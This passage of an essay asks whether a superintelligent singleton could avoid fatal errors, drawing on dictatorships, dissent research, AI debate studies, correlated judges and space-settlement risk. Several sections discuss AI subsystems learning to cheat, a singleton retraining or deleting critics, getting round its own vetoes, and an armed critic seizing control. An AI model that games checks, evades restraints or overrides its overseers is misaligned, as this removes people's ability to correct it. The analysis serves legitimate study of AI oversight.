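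The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a more general form of this problem, which he called the dictator's dilemma. Wintrobe (2001) explains that every dictator is unsure how much support he has. According to an Independent Institute review of Wintrobe's 1998 book, repression makes the dictator less sure because it leads most of his opponents to pose as supporters. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models this dilemma formally. If a regime is repressive enough, neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how popular the ruler is. He must then either mobilise against a revolt that may not be coming or risk being unprepared if it is.

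Wintrobe wrote mainly about a ruler's popularity, but people afraid to admit they dislike a ruler will probably also be afraid to say his farm policy has failed. Egorov and Sonin (2024) add that dictators tend to surround themselves with loyal but incompetent subordinates, who may not notice a failure.

A ruler who knows that his subordinates exaggerate can try to discount what they say. Fan and colleagues cite a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which a rational supervisor does this correctly, so exaggeration makes the reports less informative but does not bias his decisions in any particular direction. In practice, Tan allowed for exaggeration, but his estimate was still wrong by a factor of two. Fan and colleagues suspect that Mao's wishful thinking kept him from discounting the reports enough.

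### Famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen claimed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. A free press reports hunger early, and a government that faces elections has a strong reason to respond. Sen contrasted the Chinese famine with the record of India, which suffered a terrible famine in 1943 under British rule but none on that scale after independence.

Critics have suggested several exceptions, including the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. All three had elected governments, though researchers disagree about how many people died and whether each crisis counts as a famine. The claim becomes true by definition if its defenders answer every exception by saying that the death toll was small or that the democracy was not functioning properly. Democracies also tend to be richer and to have markets, so it is hard to separate the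 effect of elections from that of prices and trade. Meng and colleagues note that over 60% of the twentieth century's famine deaths happened in economies without markets.

Sen himself pointed out that democracy does much less about ordinary hunger than about famine. In 1989 he and Jean Drèze calculated that with China's lower death rate in normal years, India would have avoided more deaths every eight years or so than the Chinese famine caused. A high death rate that hardly changes from year to year gets less news coverage than a sudden famine.

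A democracy can also keep a false theory of heredity for decades. In the early twentieth century, many American states passed laws to sterilise people with supposed hereditary defects, especially "feeble-mindedness". The British geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated in 1917 that, even if a single recessive gene caused the condition, preventing everyone who had it from having children would take more than 8,000 years to reduce it from one person in 100 to one in 100,000. His calculation was public, and people could agree with it without being punished. The Supreme Court still upheld sterilisation in 1927. In all, the states sterilised more than 60,000 people, continuing into the 1970s. Most of the victims were poor and had no powerful advocates.

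Autocracies sometimes correct themselves. China responded quickly to the 1954 floods and later introduced market reforms without an election. In Mozambique, Samora Machel's one-party government nationalised all private land, and the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under his rule. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor from the same party moved towards free markets and peace with the rebels, and growth averaged 2.4% a year.

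### Growth after a leader's death

Individual cases can't show whether unchecked rulers usually do worse, because people remember the disasters. Economic conditions also often help bring leaders to power or remove them, which makes it hard to tell what a leader caused. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, and tested whether the change was larger than the usual fluctuations in that country's growth.

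Jones and Olken estimate that replacing an average autocrat with one who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest where the autocrat ruled without political parties or a legislature. They found no detectable effect in democracies.

The leaders' deaths did not raise or lower growth on average. Some countries lost a bad ruler and others a good one, so the result shows that unchecked leaders matter more, but not that they are generally worse. The sample is also small, especially after Jones and Olken divide it by type of government, so leaders in democracies could have an effect too small to detect. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that few individual leaders made a statistically significant difference to growth, so growth figures alone are weak grounds for crediting or blaming a particular ruler.

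### A wider range of outcomes

A country's fortunes should vary more when more depends on one person's judgement. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, tested this with data from 184 countries, some of it going back to 1789. The table shows growth in income per person, averaged over each decade in each country.

| Annual growth over a decade | Autocracies | Democracies |
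|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Worst tenth of decades | −1.6% or lower | 0.1% or lower |
| Worst twentieth of decades | −2.7% or lower | −0.5% or lower |

If income per person falls by 2.7% a year, an economy loses about a quarter of it in ten years. If it falls by 0.5% a year, the loss is about 5%. *The autocratic gamble* also finds that long-term growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, even when the richer countries are excluded. In a study of growth episodes, Kunal Sen and Lant Pritchett found that democracies are likely to prevent large collapses but do not necessarily do better when growth is accelerating.

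Some of the difference probably comes from the countries themselves rather than their form of government. When Knutsen compared countries with their own past, the difference in year-to-year volatility was no longer statistically significant if governments were classed only as democracies or autocracies, but it remained significant with a finer measure of democracy.

The absence of elections may matter less for economic growth than the concentration of power. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, used data from 1960 to 2010 to separate autocracies run by one person or a small elite from those with strong parties or other institutions. Autocracies with strong institutions grew about as fast as democracies. On two of the six measures of personal rule, countries under it grew more slowly, and a country that moved to it from democracy lost about 1% of its income in the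 first year. The other four showed no clear penalty, and the six measures often disagree about which rulers count as personalist. Blattman and colleagues attribute the penalty to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. Bad information could contribute to all three, but they did not measure it.

A singleton concentrates power more than any of these governments did, so its outcomes might also vary more widely. The worst outcomes would matter most if a bad enough one were permanent. Growth figures can't show how likely a permanent one is, because all of these countries still had people and some kind of economy after their worst decade.

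### How much of this applies to a superintelligence

A superintelligence should rarely make Mao's mistake of overestimating the grain harvest. An AI subsystem that shares the singleton's goals may have no motive to hide a bad harvest, since it would not want a promotion or fear a labour camp. The singleton could also check the harvest itself. Satellite images can already be used to estimate crops across whole countries, and a system with sensors in every field would not need reports from village, county and provincial officials.

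Even without fear, reports can become distorted if the singleton selects its subsystems by what they report. Suppose 100 subsystems run equally productive farms, and each honestly estimates its own yield with a typical random error of 10%. If the singleton picks the subsystem with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 25% too high on average. If the errors come from how the subsystems measure yields, copying the winner to every farm will also copy a method that overestimates them. A singleton that understood this could correct for it, but, like Tan, it would have to know how large the errors were. Subsystems could also learn to cheat without being threatened, as one agent did in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments.

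A ruler can hold a false belief without being misled by subordinates. A superintelligence that trusts a wrong theory over its measurements may replace or recalibrate any sensor that contradicts the theory, until all its data agree with it. The Chinese Communist Party did much the same when it treated officials who reported poor harvests as rightists. A superintelligence may be less prone to wishful thinking than Mao was, and it could test its sensors in ways that do not assume the theory. But it would see no reason to run those tests unless it already suspected the theory was wrong.

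These governments could also correct errors when their leaders died or were removed. Lysenko lost his position only after Khrushchev did, and China's growth rose from 1.7% a year under Mao to 5.9% afterwards. A singleton might never have a successor with different beliefs. It could still change its mind, as Mao did about the Leap in 1961, but the system that had made the mistake would still be in charge.

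China and the Soviet Union could also get food and knowledge from other countries. China could buy grain abroad in 1961. Soviet biologists could read foreign research on DNA, and Soviet farmers could compare their maize with high-yielding American hybrids. Even with these comparisons available, the Soviet government took sixteen years to lift its ban on genetics. A singleton that banned a correct theory would have no foreign harvests to compare with its own.

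## Dissent and red teams inside a single system

Soviet physicists could speak against Lysenko because the state needed them to build nuclear weapons. They worked for the government whose mistake they opposed, so insiders can sometimes correct a ruler who has no outside checks. A singleton could try to build such critics on purpose.

The singleton could order some of its subsystems to argue against every major plan, or give a separate body a veto over certain actions. It could make decisions through a parliament whose members hold different values. It could also train several systems separately and compare their judgements, or run an earlier version of itself and ask for its opinion. These designs protect against different mistakes. A parliament might notice that a plan sacrifices something important, but if all its members read the same faulty safety report on an experiment, they will all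 believe the experiment is safe. An earlier version might notice that the singleton's goals have drifted, but it would know less physics.

### Two teams for one experiment

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, recommended assigning two teams to the safety of the Brookhaven collider, one to argue that the experiment was safe and the other to look for flaws in that argument and for dangers nobody had considered. Researchers often ignore a hypothesis that has at best a 1% chance of being right. This saves time in everyday work, but Kent thought it was far too careless when the Earth is at stake.

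Kent wrote his paper as a contribution from the second team, and he found several gaps. The official reviewers had based their limits on the Moon's survival of cosmic-ray collisions involving iron, but the collider would smash gold into gold. If only collisions between such heavy nuclei made dangerous strange matter, the Moon's survival would set no useful limit. Another argument was that strange matter made in space would end up in stars and make them explode more often than astronomers observe. Kent replied that lumps of strange matter might decay before they reached a star but still last long enough to destroy the Earth. He also questioned the assumption that positively charged lumps were harmless, since they might start a runaway reaction if somebody sent contaminated equipment into the Sun.

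None of this showed that the collider was dangerous, and Kent did not dispute the theoretical arguments for its safety. But he found the gaps because he looked for them, which the original reviewers had less reason to do.

Kent credited the idea of two teams to the physicist Francesco Calogero, who called them a blue team and a red team in *Might a laboratory experiment now being planned destroy planet Earth* (2001). As he understood it, builders of nuclear power plants use roughly this procedure. The organisation planning the plant sets up the blue team, and the authority that must approve it sets up the red team. The red team therefore answers to somebody who can refuse permission, whereas a singleton would be both the applicant and the licensing authority.

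### Assigned and sincere dissent

From 1587 until 1983, the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against each proposed saint. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk combined the results of psychology experiments on how well assigned critics work. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

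The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which people discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The other members' messages were scripted. Some participants faced a dissenter who seemed sincere. Others read the same arguments but knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced sincere dissent then considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons why they had been right.

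The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) included a devil's advocate who was known to believe what she was arguing. She did no better than the other devil's advocates. Only sincere dissent led participants to propose more and better solutions to a management problem. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with somebody who is playing a part, since they can't hope to change that person's mind.

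Other studies found more benefit from assigned critics. Roberto (2012) reports that teams with a devil's advocate did much better than teams without one when each member held different information. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found that real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for evidence that they were right. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist with losing investments. An assigned critic therefore seems better than none, but worse than somebody who really disagrees.

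Even a dissenter who is wrong can help. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. In most groups, each member had only part of the information, and nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew.

| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
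|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Disagreed, but all preferred wrong candidates | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 62% |
| All had complete information | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 70% longer than groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 54%. The difference between the first two rows is only just statistically significant, because the 7% is two groups out of 28.

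These findings may not all apply to machines. If people dismiss a devil's advocate because they know it is an act, a superintelligence might avoid the problem by judging the argument on its merits. The experiment with job candidates probably has a more general lesson, because the groups that disagreed did better mainly by sharing more of what each member knew. Critics that read the same memory as the singleton would have no new information to share. The singleton would do better to give them their own instruments so that they can collect evidence it has not seen.

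The singleton's authority could also be a problem. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that groups with a directive leader are more biased towards information that supports their preferred choice. A singleton could direct its subsystems more completely than any human leader directs a group.

### What a thousand judges are worth

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to trust large groups. Suppose judges vote on a question with two possible answers, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. A majority of 101 judges is then right 98% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of judges grows, provided that each judge is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, that chance approaches zero.

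A singleton could easily create a thousand judges, but they would not be independent. Suppose that each judge estimates some quantity, that the errors all have the same variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Averaging n estimates adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divides the total by n². The variance of the average is therefore

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

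The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the same formula that limits the value of asking many language models:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, a thousand judges are worth 3.3 independent ones, and so are a million, because m can never exceed 1/ρ.

For votes, the average correlation between judges' errors matters less than which questions they get wrong together. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on nine questions in ten, but only 20% of the time on the tenth, which contains a tempting mistake. A single judge is then right on 83% of all questions, and the errors have a correlation of about 0.3. A majority of a thousand judges gets practically all the ordinary questions right and practically all the tempting ones wrong, so it is right 90% of the time. It does better than one judge overall but worse on the tempting questions, which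 one judge gets right a fifth of the time, a majority of three a tenth of the time, and a majority of a thousand almost never. If an experiment is dangerous for a reason that most of the singleton's judges would overlook, adding more judges makes approval more likely.

Adding one judge with unrelated errors can help more than adding any number of similar ones. One such judge raises the combined worth of the thousand estimators from 3.3 to 4.3, while a million more of the original kind raise it by less than 0.01. To get this benefit, the singleton has to give the new judge about 23% of the weight and each of the others less than 0.1%. An ordinary average or vote would give the new judge almost no influence.

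Giving a critic a veto greatly increases its influence, but also lets it block sound plans by mistake. If ten critics each have a veto and wrongly object to 5% of sound plans, and their mistakes are independent, together they will block about 40% of sound plans. Adding critics may also do little to improve safety. If a quarter of fatal flaws are undetectable to every critic, even a thousand critics will miss at least that quarter.

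### AI models that debate

In an AI debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. This usually works better than asking one model once, but takes much more computing. It is fairer to compare debate with using the same amount of computing to generate independent answers and taking the most common one.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made this comparison with 23 small models. Teams of three models that debated for three rounds scored about 3 to 7 percentage points higher than a single answer on three of the tests. The advantage disappeared when the teams were compared with a vote among nine independent answers, which used the same budget. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) also found that debate and independent voting differed by less than one point at equal budgets. Debate and voting both beat letting one model think for longer, by about ten points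 in one case and almost nothing in another. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making several attempts, whether or not the models discuss them.

Discussion can also make the answers worse. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared copies of a model that debated with copies that revised their answers in isolation. In four comparisons, debate scored 2 to 6 points lower, and in a fifth it scored 28 points lower, while using more than twice as much text. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which agents gave up correct answers to join a mistaken consensus. In one of those studies, agents did this more often than they corrected wrong answers.

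In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, corrections outnumbered harmful changes. When most members started with the wrong answer, teams of different models recovered 64% of the time, compared with 43% for teams using a single model. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was only slightly better than voting on average, because many gains on some questions were offset by losses on others.

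Debate did better in *RedDebate* (2025), where it reduced unsafe answers more than self-critique did, even when both used the same amount of text. This does not necessarily conflict with the other results, since debate and voting both provide a second opinion and self-critique does not. It suggests that debate may be more useful for finding danger than for solving arithmetic problems.

A committee also can't easily make up for a lack of ability. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reports that a model with 8 billion parameters did worse in every multi-step arrangement tested than a related model with 70 billion parameters did with a single answer. A singleton that asked a panel of its earlier versions to check new physics might have the same problem.

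Most of these experiments used small models and questions with known answers, and they usually gave every model the same information. They therefore provide little evidence about debates in which each superintelligence has information that the others lack. Disagreement helped human groups most in that situation.

### A parliament of values

A singleton might get sincere disagreement by building subsystems with different goals. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a version of this for a person unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be correct. The delegates trade votes across issues, propose compromises and then vote. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote, which gives the majority a reason to bargain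 with minorities.

The parliament limits the influence of fanatical theories. A theory with a 1% chance of being correct gets only 1% of the delegates, however much value would be at stake if it were correct.

A minority that cared mainly about survival could trade its votes on other issues for a ban on a dangerous experiment. But a reckless minority could bargain in the same way, and the random vote would give it another chance to win every time the question came up. If 5% of the delegates voted for the experiment every year, and no deal changed their votes, the experiment would have a 99.4% chance of going ahead within a century. Newberry and Ord's method may suit decisions that a person can reconsider, but a singleton would need a different voting rule for actions that could end everything.

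### When the singleton can overrule its critics

Calogero describes an independent French committee on major risks, set up under President Mitterrand, that had the unusual power to choose its own subjects and publish its findings without permission. The committee examined the dangers of a planned high-speed railway that would pass close to a nuclear power station. Soon afterwards, a single line in a budget bill abolished the committee without explanation. Calogero suspects the railway was the reason.

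A singleton could overrule, retrain or delete a critic, even without a bad motive. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a stable institution could use tools that read its AI systems' thoughts to look for doubts about its founding principles. In most cases, it could then find the cause and modify the AI's design. This would help preserve the institution's goals, but it could remove a critic that had correctly found a mistake in them.

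Retraining can ruin a critic even if the singleton only wants it to be more accurate. Suppose that one proposed experiment in a million has a fatal flaw that the singleton has missed. A critic detects 90% of these flaws, but also objects to 5% of sound experiments. When it objects, the chance of a real flaw is

(0.000001 × 0.9) / (0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.999999 × 0.05)

or about 1 in 56,000. Nearly all its objections are false alarms. If the singleton retrained the critic after each one, it would probably end up with a critic that never objected. Yet over a million proposed experiments, heeding every objection would raise the chance of survival from 37% to about 90%.

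Finding a flaw also achieves little if the critic can't reopen the decision. The Brookhaven reviewers withdrew their claim of a comfortable safety margin after Kent criticised it, but he understood that the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on their original report. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get a new authorisation after the revision.

A critic that the singleton could not overrule would have real independence, but the singleton would then no longer control everything in its domain. The two together could reasonably still count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, which allows for a democratic world republic. They would jointly form the highest authority, as a government and a constitutional court do in a state, but there would no longer be a single chain of command. The critic would need its own hardware and energy, and perhaps its own weapons,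 to stop the rest of the system from switching it off. If its goals drifted, it might use these to take control, and the rest of the system might be unable to repair it.

### Would a far-sighted singleton bind itself?

A defender of the singleton could say that it would foresee these problems and bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. While it was still thinking clearly, the singleton could create a critic with an unbreakable veto. In the example above, each vetoed experiment would have a 99.998% chance of being safe, so a confident singleton might be tempted to override the veto every time, but it would do better over the long run if it couldn't.

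But a singleton with good judgement would not need to be bound by a veto. After an objection, it would compare the 1-in-56,000 chance of losing everything with what it hoped to gain, and would usually cancel the experiment. Binding helps only if the singleton's judgement or goals might later get worse. A singleton that recognised this possibility would have good reason to bind itself, but one that was already overconfident would be less likely to create the veto, even though it would need it more.

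The binding would also have to hold. Ulysses relied on sailors he had not built and ropes he could not break, but a singleton would have designed both its critic and its restraints, and it might have millions of years to find a way around them. Distance could make this harder. If the singleton put an essential part of the experiment under the control of a system ten light-years away, a request for permission would take at least twenty years to answer. That would prevent a hasty decision, but a patient singleton could build a replacement for the part.

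A permanent veto would preserve the critic's mistakes too. If the critic wrongly believed that a necessary repair was dangerous, the singleton might be unable to save itself. The singleton could reduce this danger by limiting the veto to actions that could destroy the whole domain and that could safely wait. This would cover many physics experiments but exclude urgent repairs. Somebody would still have to decide which actions the veto covered, and if the singleton decided, it could mistake a dangerous experiment for a routine one.

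Kent recommends a milder form of binding for human institutions. He wants them to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to have experts with no stake in it examine whether the risk is really that low. A singleton could adopt the first part without creating a rival by writing down its limit in advance. But it would also calculate each experiment's risk itself, so an error in its understanding of physics could make a deadly experiment appear to fall within the limit.

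## Whether one controller is safer than many

A critic outside the singleton might catch an error in its physics. But a world that allows independent critics also allows independent experimenters, any of whom could make the same error. Whether a hundred separate powers would be safer than one depends mainly on how far the effects of a mistake can spread.

### One actor or a hundred

Suppose there are n independent actors, and each has a probability p of making a fatal mistake in a given century. If the mistake releases a spreading hazard, a single failure destroys everything. The chance of this is

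1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the hazard is local, the survivors can resettle what the others lost. Everything is lost only if all the actors fail in the same century, which has a chance of

pⁿ

With 100 actors and a 1% chance each, the total risk from the spreading hazard is 63%, while the total risk from the local hazard is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. A lone actor would face a 1% risk from either.

These figures change if the actors share some causes of failure. The table uses the beta-factor model, in which a fixed share of each actor's risk comes from a cause that makes all of them fail together.

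| Share of risk from a common cause | 100 actors, spreading hazard | 100 actors, local hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ |
| 5% | 62% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.5% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

When actors share causes of failure, they tend to fail together, so there are fewer centuries in which any of them fails but more in which all of them do. Even a small overlap in causes removes most of the protection that having many actors gives against local hazards, while hardly reducing the danger from hazards that spread. A hundred exact copies that always fail together are as safe as one actor.

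Real settlements would face both kinds of hazard at once. In a comment on a 2025 post about space settlement, Toby Ord supposes that each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. The total risk per century is then about

0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000

as long as n is not too large. It falls from 10% with one planet to 1% with two, and reaches a minimum of seven in a million with six. Beyond that, each new planet adds more danger than protection. With a million planets, the risk is 63%. Ord chose these numbers arbitrarily, but the pattern holds for many others. If 1% of each planet's local risk came from a shared cause, six planets would still be the best number, but the minimum risk would be about 0.1%, over a hundred times higher.

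The n in these formulas counts independent chances of disaster, which is not always the number of governments. A singleton that ran 100 accelerators, each with its own 1% chance of an accident, would face the same 63% risk as 100 rivals with one accelerator each. But the singleton could run an experiment once and use the result everywhere, while rivals that kept their results secret would each have to repeat it.

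### The unilateralist's curse

Independent actors can cause a disaster even if they all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can carry out a project that affects everyone. Each member estimates the project's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Whether the project goes ahead then depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high when there are many. In 1859, many people could have released rabbits in Australia, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it. He reportedly thought that a few could do little harm.

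Suppose a project's true value is −1, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One agent then has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. If N agents judge independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.84ᴺ

This is about 50% with four agents, 82% with ten and practically 100% with a hundred.

One remedy is for each agent to require a higher estimate of the benefit before acting, as a careful bidder at an auction offers less than the item seems to be worth. Another is to let one member decide for the group. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a rule that only the tallest person may decide. Such a rule, like a singleton, removes the group's bias towards action but gives no protection against the sole decision-maker's own errors.

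A majority vote does better than either a singleton or letting any agent act alone. In the same example with five agents, the chance of a mistaken go-ahead is 58% if anyone can act, 16% if one agent decides for all, and 3% if a majority decides. These figures assume that errors are independent, which might not be true of a singleton's internal judges. Requiring unanimous agreement would lower the chance to about 1 in 10,000, but any one member could then block a good project. If the project's true value were +1, this would happen 58% of the time.

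Bostrom and colleagues admit that history gives their argument mixed support. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Much scientific and social progress also came from people who defied the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the successes may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. The historical record also can't include a unilateral action that killed everyone, so it is a poor guide to the case that matters most here.

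### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point be extremely likely to be devastated, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

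He describes several kinds of black ball. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few destructive people could ruin civilisation. A weapon could give a great advantage to whichever state struck first. An activity could be profitable for each person but disastrous once billions of people did it. A world authority with enough surveillance and power could in principle deal with all of these, because the danger comes from many actors that nobody controls.

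Bostrom's remaining category, "surprising strangelets", is closer to a singleton's own mistakes. It covers only disasters that well-coordinated actors would still cause because they wrongly believed the benefits outweighed the risks, so unification alone would not prevent them. In his example, a physics experiment unexpectedly starts converting the planet into strange matter.

A single controller could give people time to discover the danger. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. Its leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb. A single controller could have taken the ten years. Caution by one of several powers achieves less, because others may run the same experiment anyway.

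In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen gives an example of a danger that nobody would suspect. He describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there because carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. But a little oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the magnesium, which burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire would spread across the planet. Once the inhabitants understood the chemistry, a world government could ban the equipment needed to start such a fire. Before then, its own chemists might start one by accident, just as anyone else might.

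### Stone's case against independent star systems

Jordan Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that settling other planets would eventually make human extinction more likely. People often propose settlement as a way to prevent extinction, and it does protect against local hazards such as asteroids, nuclear war and exploding stars. But Stone lists ten dangers that might destroy a civilisation of any size, including vacuum decay, strange matter and self-replicating machines built to kill. If hundreds of millions of independent star systems could each start such a disaster, Stone argues, one of them almost certainly would eventually.

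Very small risks can add up to a likely disaster. If 100 million systems each had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of destroying everything, the chance of disaster within a million years would be 63%. With 100 billion systems, it would reach 63% within a thousand years.

Stone concludes that settlers should not leave until a system of government can prevent every such disaster. That system would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, resist any attempt to overthrow or evade it, know every route to disaster, watch for them all and have the power to intervene. Stone says several of these requirements "basically describe God" and suggests that a superintelligence might be necessary.

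The arithmetic is right, but disaster isn't inevitable. The risk could fall fast enough for the total to stay finite, and some of the dangers may not exist, as Michael St Jules notes in the discussion of the post. As with a suspected design fault, the total risk can't exceed the chance that the disaster is possible at all, however many systems there are, because the same physics applies to all of them. Stone replied that a civilisation might be unable to tell a zero risk from a tiny one. This is a serious difficulty, because 100 billion systems with a one-in-a-billion risk each per century could be expected to produce a disaster within about a year.

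### Finnveden's reply and the travelling monitors

Lukas Finnveden, co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, thinks interstellar settlement will probably not doom the future. He expects it to be so slow and difficult that very capable AI will come first and have plenty of time to find solutions, if it has the right goals. He also doubts several items on Stone's list. An advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy hostile self-replicating machines before they became too strong. Attacks from far away must also concentrate energy on a small target, which the defenders could move unpredictably. Finnveden admits this is only one argument, but he puts the chance that attack beats defence in space at under 50%.

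Neither point applies to vacuum decay, because there is no defense against it. The dispute is about whether anyone could start it. Stone was persuaded by the survey answer that unlimited technology could do anything physics allows. Finnveden replies that physics can describe a black hole with a mass of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

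A commenter named Buck suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from doing anything forbidden. This is probably the most practical answer to Stone, because it removes the need for instructions from a distant capital. It also reduces the number of independent decisions, since a billion settlements with identical monitors would in effect have one policy on dangerous experiments.

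However, identical monitors would have identical blind spots. If they all classified a deadly experiment as safe, any of a billion settlements could run it. Their makers could correct the rules by radio, but a correction would take 50,000 years to reach a settlement 50,000 light-years away. A mistaken correction would travel just as fast and might disable the monitors one after another.

### Many small chances or one shared judgement

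One reader told Stone that a superintelligence would already control all settled territory before interstellar travel began, so nobody there could start such a disaster. That control would stop reckless settlers, but it would prevent catastrophe only if the superintelligence itself made no fatal mistakes. A single authority replaces many small chances of disaster with one judgement that applies everywhere, and if that judgement is wrong, nobody is free to act on a better one.

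The mistake could also be excessive caution. Robin Hanson worries in Overcoming Bias that a world government might decide to prevent the colonisation of the universe. With a hundred independent powers, any one of them could begin it, whereas a singleton that mistakenly refused could prevent it forever.

The objection is strongest for local hazards, where different judgements let some actors survive. For spreading hazards, separate powers are safer only if they restrain one another well. Suppose that outside checks fail to stop a fraction q of the fatal mistakes that n powers would otherwise make. The total risk is then about npq when it is small. A singleton with the same chance of a mistake, and no outside checks, has a risk of p. The separate powers are therefore safer only if

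q < 1/n

To be safer than a singleton, two powers would need to stop just over half of each other's fatal mistakes. A hundred would need to stop more than 99%, and a million would need to stop all but one in a million. This favours a small number of powers that can inspect each other closely over a large number that can't. The comparison depends heavily on assuming that every power, including a singleton, is equally likely to make a fatal mistake. If having no critics made a singleton ten times as likely to make one, ten powers would be about as safe even if they never stopped one another.

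### Independent powers under one ban

Powers could govern themselves in most matters and jointly enforce a ban on a few experiments. If each of 100 powers has a 1% chance per century of triggering a spreading hazard, and the ban stops 99% of the attempts, the total risk from that hazard falls from 63% to 1%, the same as for a lone controller. The powers also keep their protection against local hazards, so in this simple model they are safer overall than a lone controller.

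Scientists have briefly managed something like this. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms because they worried about its safety. As Bostrom and colleagues describe, the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, which led to guidelines for resuming the work. But those scientists could meet and agree, and their pause lasted less than a year, while a ban among star systems would have to last for millions of years.

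Ord has long thought that humanity should bind its settlements to a common constitution, which could, for example, forbid them to attack one another. He also suggests that almost no settlements should be able to cause a galaxy-wide disaster. People in the rest could live with simple technology or in virtual worlds that gave them no way to affect anything outside.

In a follow-up post, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone considers limiting each civilisation to less energy than it would need to start a disaster. This would work only if the disaster required a great deal of energy. The energy calculated for a bubble of Higgs vacuum is only 500 joules, so a ban might have to cover precise equipment instead, although building that equipment could still take enormous resources. Civilisations could also combine their allowances, so somebody would have to enforce the limit.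 An enforcer with far more resources than anyone else might start the disaster itself. If the civilisations policed one another, a few might decide that the limit was foolish and pool their allowances.

The post also proposes building monitoring into every civilisation's infrastructure. The system would delete whatever was irrelevant to the banned activities and alert others to anything suspicious, but it could not act alone. That reduces the danger from a faulty monitor, though the others would have to respond in time. Stone also thinks that civilisations might independently reach the same moral conclusions and choose not to take such risks. But even civilisations with identical values could estimate the danger differently, which is enough to produce the unilateralist's curse.

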